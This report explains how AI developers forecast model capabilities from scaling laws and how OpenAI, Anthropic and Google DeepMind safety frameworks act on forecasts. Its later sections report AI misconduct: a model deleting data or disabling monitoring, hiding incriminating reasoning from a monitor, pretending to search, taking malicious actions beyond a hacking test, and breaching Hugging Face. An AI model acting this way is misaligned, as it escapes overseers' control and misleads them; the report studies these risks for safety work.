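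Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) established this approach for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, which included Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (weights) to 1.5 billion. Loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data or computing power, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, while the network's shape made little difference. Their formulas had no irreducible term, though the team noted that the curves would eventually have to flatten.

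The curves fitted well, but some of the advice the team drew from them was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a company with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of a training schedule of the same length for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Hoffmann's team predicted that the computing budget used for Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, would produce a better model if it were spent on one a quarter of the size with about four times as much text. The team trained this model, Chinchilla, and it beat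 Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Engineers often reduce this result to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget, and developers deliberately train some small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offered the first theory that predicts the exponents in scaling laws when data is the limiting factor. The theory needs only two properties of the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. Its predictions closely matched experiments, but these used small models and two modest collections of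 text. For a frontier run, companies still measure the exponent b on small models and rely on it to hold at larger scale.

### How well OpenAI predicted GPT-4

OpenAI gave the best-known public demonstration of the method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its engineers fitted the formula to smaller models trained with about 10,000 times less computing power, then used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after the run started, without looking at any partial results, and it was highly accurate.

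The engineers also forecast GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises that comes closer to measuring a useful skill. They based the forecast on models trained with about 1,000 times less computing power. They extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the share of problems solved. They left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded their predictions before training ended. Most of the predictions were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

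This method works only if the small models succeed at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero has no logarithm. Forecasters face the same difficulty with any dangerous task that no existing model can do, because they have no successes to extrapolate from.

Some abilities were hard to predict even though small models had measurable scores. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

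### From loss to ability

A company that knows the loss of its next model still has to work out what the model will be able to do, which is hard for long tasks. In a simplified example, a cyberattack has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, and the attacker cannot repair a mistake. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 0.5% of attempts (0.9^50). At 95% per step, it succeeds in 7.7% of attempts, and at 98%, in 36%. If testers count only completed attacks, they'll see almost no successes for a long time and then a steep rise, even though the model's accuracy on each step improved gradually.

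Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so their success also depends on how well they do this. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text. Working cyberattacks make up a tiny fraction of that text, so a model could get much better at writing them while its loss barely changed.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, when performance jumped. Prompting techniques can also be emergent. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only when training compute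 reached about 10^23 FLOPs, so testers who tried it on a small model would have dismissed it.

Wei and colleagues also show how easily people misread a flat performance curve. In a test called Word in Context, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective caused the failure. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and several times more computing power.

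*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the models. An addition answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is correct. When Schaeffer's team gave credit for each correct digit, scores improved gradually with model size, according to Quanta Magazine. Wei's team had anticipated part of this argument. On six tasks that looked emergent, they found that the loss was already improving while the scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that this did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise sharply, and that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where no answer is partly correct.

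Later work supports a position between the two. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used a smooth measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer, on two large exam-style benchmarks. Performance still rose sharply only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that training the same model several times from different random starting points can produce two separate clusters of results, with some runs acquiring an ability and others not. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps, but researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures and inside models during a single run. Nobody yet knows which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in how a model works internally.

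Settling this dispute would not be enough for a company to forecast what a planned run will produce. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smoother measures after the abilities had appeared, whereas a forecaster has to choose the right measure beforehand and know what value of it would be dangerous. Similarly, companies can predict loss well, so they could predict when a model will cross the loss threshold, but they learn where that threshold lies only from a model that has already crossed it.

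### Predicting benchmark scores

Researchers have had some success predicting test scores directly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, so no single type of formula fits them all. They instead trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones and its loss on individual tokens, rather than its average loss. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula. They trained it on openly published models whose developers had released many snapshots. To use the same method for dangerous abilities, a frontier company would need a similar history for each one.

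Agents are harder to forecast because their results depend on both the model and the tools and instructions around it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by how well each would have predicted the scores of 38 existing models. For its forecasts, it used a two-step method that estimates a model's general strength from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that strength. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, it predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would reach 87% and agents with simple tools and prompts would reach 54%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81%, so the 87% forecast was a little high.

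The 33-point difference between those two predictions comes mostly from elicitation. It is larger than the difference between many successive models, so a company that forecasts from its own basic setup could badly underestimate what a determined user will achieve. A forecast based on release dates also describes the whole industry, so a company can't use it to predict what doubling the size of its next run would produce.

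Models can also become too capable for existing benchmarks to measure, as Anthropic found when it tested Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Forecasters can't fit a useful curve to scores this close to the maximum.

### What pretraining compute leaves out

The formula for loss has one input, the computing power used in pretraining. In 2020, that figure was a reasonable summary of a language model. Developers have since found several ways to make a model more capable without changing the amount of computing power used in pretraining.

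Reinforcement learning (RL) is the largest influence on a model's capabilities that pretraining loss does not capture. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, used only 3.75% as much computing power for RL as for pretraining. It also reports that OpenAI increased RL computing power more than tenfold between its first two major reasoning models, o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

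Developers and users can also use more computing power while a model is working (inference-time computing), letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep one that works. In the 50-step attack example, a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time looks harmless in a test with ten attempts. But an attacker who makes 200 attempts and can recognize success has a nearly two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Better tools have a similar effect, because a model that can run its own code and read the error messages doesn't have to get everything right the first time. Pimpale and colleagues left out recent gains from inference-time computing and warned that this might make their forecasts too cautious.

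These gains also arrive after pretraining has ended, sometimes months after release. They complicate any plan that uses multiples of computing power to decide when to retest a model.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

A developer would therefore like to have a scaling law for RL as well, especially now that RL runs are large enough for OpenAI to put one on hold. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). They found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than the kind used for loss:

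R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after RL with an amount of compute C. This share starts at R₀ and rises toward a ceiling, A. At C_mid the model has made half of the total gain, and B determines how steep the rise is. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model then solves 40% of the problems after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000.

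To test the formula, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly measured its success on 1,000 problems held out of training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the actual results followed it closely. In a second test with a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

The ceiling depends heavily on the recipe, the exact way engineers set up the training. When the team did the arithmetic in the model's last layer with greater precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs turned out worse in long ones. A forecast for one recipe therefore stops being valid once a company's researchers find a better one,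 which they are constantly trying to do.

Researchers also disagree about which formula to use. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the leveling-off usually appears only late in training, far beyond the budget of most RL experiments. Several groups use a simpler formula, in which every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Both formulas fit the existing data almost perfectly, but they can lead to very different forecasts, as extending the invented example above shows.

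| RL computing power (GPU-hours) | S-shaped curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 90,000 | 56% | 60% |
| 810,000 | just under 60% | 80% |

In the same study, predictions were highly reliable for mathematics up to about twice the computing power used for the fit, but they varied more for coding and planning, where RL training is noisier. By comparison, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss at about 10,000 times the computing power used for its fit. Coding and planning are also much closer than school mathematics to the skills an AI would need for hacking or research.

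Longer extrapolations have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports formulas that accurately predicted how well agents would play two video games when trained with up to 100 times more computing power. Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess, were much easier to predict than average game points, so the choice of measure matters for RL too.

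All these formulas predict how well a model will do on the kind of task it trains on. Developers do not train their models to build weapons, so they have no reward curve to extrapolate for that ability. If models gain it, it will probably be a side effect of training on programming, science and long projects, and someone will have to test for it separately.

### Forecasting rare behavior

A developer also needs to predict what a finished model will do once very large numbers of people use it. Testers may try a few thousand requests before release, while users of a popular model send billions. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, a test of 100 requests would almost certainly find nothing, but 100,000 requests would have a 63% chance of producing them at least once.

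In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to extrapolate from a small number of requests to a large one. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model's answer will show the behavior. This probability is usually above zero even for a request that the model nearly always refuses. They then look at how the highest probability in a set of requests grows as the set gets larger. If p is the highest probability among n requests, the logarithm of 1/p shrinks roughly as a power of n, which is the same type of curve as the one for reducible loss.

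For example, suppose the worst request out of 100 gets a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 (10^4), and the worst out of 1,000 gets one 1 time in 1,000 (10^3). The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst request out of 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about 1 time in 50, even though the worst request the testers saw got one only 1 time in 1,000.

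Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst out of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake because it gives a developer false confidence. Being within a factor of ten is good for a probability that can range over many orders of magnitude, but an error of that size could still change whether a developer releases a model.

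The experiment was easier than reality in two ways. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. The forecasts also covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test, because checking them against billions of requests would have been far too expensive.

### Simulating a release

Testers using that method must already know which behavior they are looking for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach used at OpenAI that can also reveal unexpected behavior. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and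 other AI models count how often each known kind occurs. These rates serve as the forecast, which the team checks after release by running the same counts on real conversations.

The main test covered forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes the forecasts as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at the results, but the forecasts used a method that the team had changed after the model's release. For behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had caused problems before.

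Overall, the forecasts of exact rates were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though they were usually more accurate when a rate changed considerably. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can probably fix.

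One advantage of the simulation is that models rarely seem to recognize it as a test. When the researchers had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from each type of ordinary test, 5.1% of simulated ones and 5.4% of real ones. Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. With a public collection of old chats, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's private data.

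For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the method to predict how the model would behave as a coding agent for its own staff. This is harder than simulating a chat, because an agent reads files and runs commands, and letting an untested model do that on live systems is risky. Another AI model therefore simulated the commands' responses, using a copy of the original files. To check how realistic this was, OpenAI asked a third model to tell the real session from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

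OpenAI ran 54,218 past tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission or switching off monitoring, 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. The monitor flagged neither model at its highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Even if the monitor misses nothing, zero cases in 54,218 tasks are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

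There are also reasons to doubt that Astra is only half as likely as Sol to misbehave. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI found a similar improvement after removing those tasks, but this excluded only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion. The monitor also relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be misbehavior that the monitor missed.

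Such a forecast also applies only to the kind of work in the sample. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use by its own employees. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions beyond the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

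## What the safety frameworks require, and when a forecast is enough

Developers can predict a model's loss well but not its dangerous abilities, so their safety frameworks have to cover what a company does when the evidence is incomplete. A company can act when tests show a dangerous ability, when tests cannot rule it out, or when it expects the ability to appear soon. Acting on an expectation leaves more time to build safeguards but may delay a model that turns out to be harmless. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind act on all three kinds of evidence, but at different steps and with different consequences.

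### OpenAI: High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks an area only if the harm is plausible, measurable and severe, if nobody could have caused it with the tools available in 2021, and if it would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also studies five other abilities without setting thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use.

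Each tracked area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger considerably worse. In biology, that means giving novices with only basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to make a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, that means it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

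This difference explains why High mainly restricts release while Critical also restricts development. A High biology model causes harm by helping large numbers of outsiders, so OpenAI can contain most of the danger by keeping them from using that ability. It must have effective safeguards before release and protect the weights from theft until then. A Critical model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. OpenAI warns that someone could turn a model with Critical hacking ability against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that a model able to automate AI research could create new risks faster than the company can oversee them. It therefore requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

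Hacking is a partial exception at the High level. OpenAI also requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that can work alone for long periods and get past monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

If a model reaches Critical in any area, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An appendix describes the controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI did not say whether it would publish the missing standard before resuming work.

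Forecasts matter at three points in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even if nobody has formally decided that it has. It tests a snapshot during development "if justified by our forecasts and threat models". It also requires extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach Critical capability". The requirement to halt applies only to models that have reached Critical, so a forecast alone does not stop a training run.

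The framework has no explicit rule for an ability that tests cannot rule out, but OpenAI describes its practice in a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. According to the document, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same reasoning to the Critical level, announcing that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

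OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

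In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. By September 28, almost four weeks after releasing Astra, the company was still working on rules for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in these industries. Under such a rule, the training run itself would trigger the review, so developers would not first have to forecast a particular dangerous ability.

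### Anthropic: from safety levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic's early policies defined a series of increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls, and committed the company not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic loosened this system in stages. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.

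Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and removed fixed levels for future models, although it still uses the term ASL-3 for its current protections. One reason is the limits of forecasting. Anthropic writes in the current version, 3.4, that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid". It also argues that one company cannot keep the whole industry's risk low by itself.

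The current policy has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- **New weapons:** A model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new ones.
- **Sabotage:** A widely used model has enough access and independence that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This threshold covers an ability that the company cannot rule out.
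- **Automated research:** Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or the company can "observe or expect" a doubling of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Here an expectation can be enough.

There is no separate threshold for hacking. This fits Anthropic's statement that its policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview.

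For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends that every developer go further and make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make even well-funded attackers significantly more dangerous. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations if other developers do not.

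Anthropic now accounts for its decisions mainly through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behavior, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports cover all publicly released models and some that only employees use, including any that carry out large-scale research entirely on their own.

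Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If the company concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so employees may already be using the model when outsiders first read about its dangers. The next Risk Report must examine whether the decision to use the model internally was reasonable.

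The second new instrument, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and promises to report whether it meets them, but they are not binding commitments. To prepare for automated research, for example, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic acts most clearly on expected abilities in the Roadmap, because it sets these goals before there are models that make them necessary.

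Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide what it means for training and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. Apart from some commitments that depend on what competitors do, Anthropic no longer promises to stop training automatically when a test gives a particular result. Instead, it gives a fuller and more regular account of its risks. Readers can now judge its reasoning about existing models, but they know much less about what finding would make it stop building the next one.

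### Google DeepMind: alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers AI research, misalignment, and misuse in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", where uplift means the extra help a model gives an attacker. In April 2026, the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

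The framework uses alert thresholds to handle forecasts. Google DeepMind sets them slightly below the Critical levels to flag when a Critical level "may be reached" before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the Critical level and the company prepares a response, which is usually to add safeguards. If the experts conclude that the model is still far from dangerous, the company may adjust the threshold instead.

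Two other triggers rely on different evidence. One Tracked level concerns models that are good at recognizing their situation and avoiding basic oversight. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The first Critical level for AI research requires much stronger evidence, because it applies once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has substantially sped up progress. Anthropic's comparable threshold also covers an acceleration that the company only expects.

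Reaching a threshold restricts further training much less at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". If it reaches one for AI research or misalignment, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, but not further training. The main condition on further training is adequate security for the weights. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each Critical threshold, but it can accept a different level if it judges that level adequate.

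Before releasing a model that has reached a Critical level, Google DeepMind needs a safety case and the approval of the "appropriate governance function". The framework does not name this body or its members. It also does not set out all the safeguards in advance. Like Anthropic, the company says it cannot always anticipate what future models will need, so it may choose specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold.

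| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing safeguards | **Expected:** a model is likely to cross a threshold | **Expected:** the Roadmap sets goals for future risks | **Expected:** a model crosses an alert threshold |
| Training | **Expected:** extra safeguards if Critical is forecast. **Shown or not ruled out:** Critical rules apply, including the halt | No automatic halt based on ability alone; leaders decide | **Shown:** adequate security for the weights |
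| Internal use | **Shown or not ruled out:** High hacking ability requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale use | **Not ruled out:** analysis within 30 days if a model could pose much greater risks | **Shown:** review of high-risk uses for AI research ability. **Not ruled out:** the same for loss of control |
| Release | **Shown or not ruled out:** safeguards at High and Critical | **Shown:** published analysis of a significantly more capable model | **Shown:** safeguards, with a safety case at Critical levels |
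| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed governance body |

### Meta, Amazon and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve safety policies, including those of Meta, Amazon and xAI, and lists capability thresholds as a common element. Meta's 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta planned to withhold a High-risk model from release, and to stop developing a Critical one if the company could not reduce the danger. A model counted as Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Amazon's 2025 framework covered weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and its central promise was to delay release until appropriate safeguards were in place. Both companies applied these restrictions mainly to abilities that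 an assessment had found.

xAI took a different approach in August 2025. It covered malicious use and loss of control, and set numerical limits on how its models behave. One was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information. Outsiders can check a number like this more easily than a phrase such as "severe scale". But it measures how reliably a model refuses, and a model that refuses almost every dangerous request in a test may still be very dangerous if someone finds a way around its safeguards.

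### One model at two companies

Suppose a company is halfway through a reinforcement learning run with a hypothetical model called Kestrel. Without human help, Kestrel can break into 6 of 20 well-defended test systems through previously unknown flaws. Each new snapshot does better than the last, and the company expects Kestrel to break into most of the 20 by the end of the run. The model is weak at biology and adds little to AI research.

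Kestrel would already be High at OpenAI because it automates the discovery and use of serious flaws. The company could not release it without safeguards against misuse, or use it internally on a large scale without protection against misalignment. OpenAI would also have to add safeguards to the training run straight away, because the company forecasts that Kestrel will become Critical. The Safety Advisory Group would then have to judge whether 6 systems out of 20 count as "many". If the group could not rule this out and the chief executive agreed, OpenAI would treat Kestrel as Critical. It would then have to stop training unless it had specified a Critical standard.

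At Google DeepMind, the same results would probably set off the alert for hacking. If the experts decided that Kestrel had also reached the Critical level, the company would have to secure the weights adequately and make a safety case before a general release. It could continue training Kestrel, and employees could keep using it without the safeguards against misuse. If Kestrel were also good at avoiding oversight, the company would have to assess risky internal uses, but it could still train the model.

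Both companies would delay the release, but only OpenAI might stop the training run, because they see the risks differently. Google DeepMind treats hacking mainly as something outsiders might do with a released or stolen model, and it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. OpenAI also worries about what a Critical model could do inside the company. That worry is hard to dismiss because an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

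### Vague thresholds and self-assessment

As the Kestrel example shows, a decision about a whole training run can depend on a word like "many". The frameworks contain many such words, and the company that wants to release the model decides what they mean. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misalignment during internal use. But it argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the safeguards sections generally do not specify how much assurance is enough.

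In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. The framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. It gives examples of suitable evidence, such as how much effort expert testers need to get past a safeguard, but no passing scores. The criticism on this point is therefore fair, and OpenAI could answer much of it by publishing the required levels before it tests a model.

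Critics have also questioned which dangers OpenAI chooses to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that it did not meet the criteria for severe harm and that many of the remedies have to come from society. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that a company should evaluate risks "long before they become problems". OpenAI's later governance framework includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI says monitoring models after release may be a better way to address this risk than testing them beforehand. Google DeepMind has a provisional threshold for manipulation, so an early warning of that risk could lead to action before release.

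*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, another commentary, considers the April revision an improvement but calls its new governance section thin. It also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. That is a good reason to use judgment, but it does not explain why the public cannot know who makes those judgments.

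The best argument for flexibility is that precise rules can be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level first described, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes may well reflect better knowledge, but a company that can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it needs someone outside to check its reasons.

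Anthropic largely accepts this. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. For now, its own policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It can publish its disagreements but cannot block a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can seek independent expert opinions but does not have to.

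Outsiders also cannot always tell who is doing the internal work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

Clearer thresholds and independent reviewers would still not protect a company from a forecast that is too low. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring during all RL training and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It still has to judge a model's general capability to apply this rule, but it no longer has to predict which particular danger will appear.

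## Safety margins between one test and the next

Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities only occasionally, because a thorough test takes a lot of time. Between tests, training continues, engineers give the model better tools, and after release users find prompts that draw out more ability than the testers did. If a company waits to act until a test shows the dangerous level, the model may have passed that level weeks earlier. The early safety frameworks therefore included a safety margin, a gap between the level at which the company acts and the level it regards as dangerous. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first expressed this margin as a multiple of effective compute, but both have since dropped the numbers.

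### The fourfold and sixfold rules

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, combined a test interval with a safety margin. The company would test for the next level of danger after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while the model still had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

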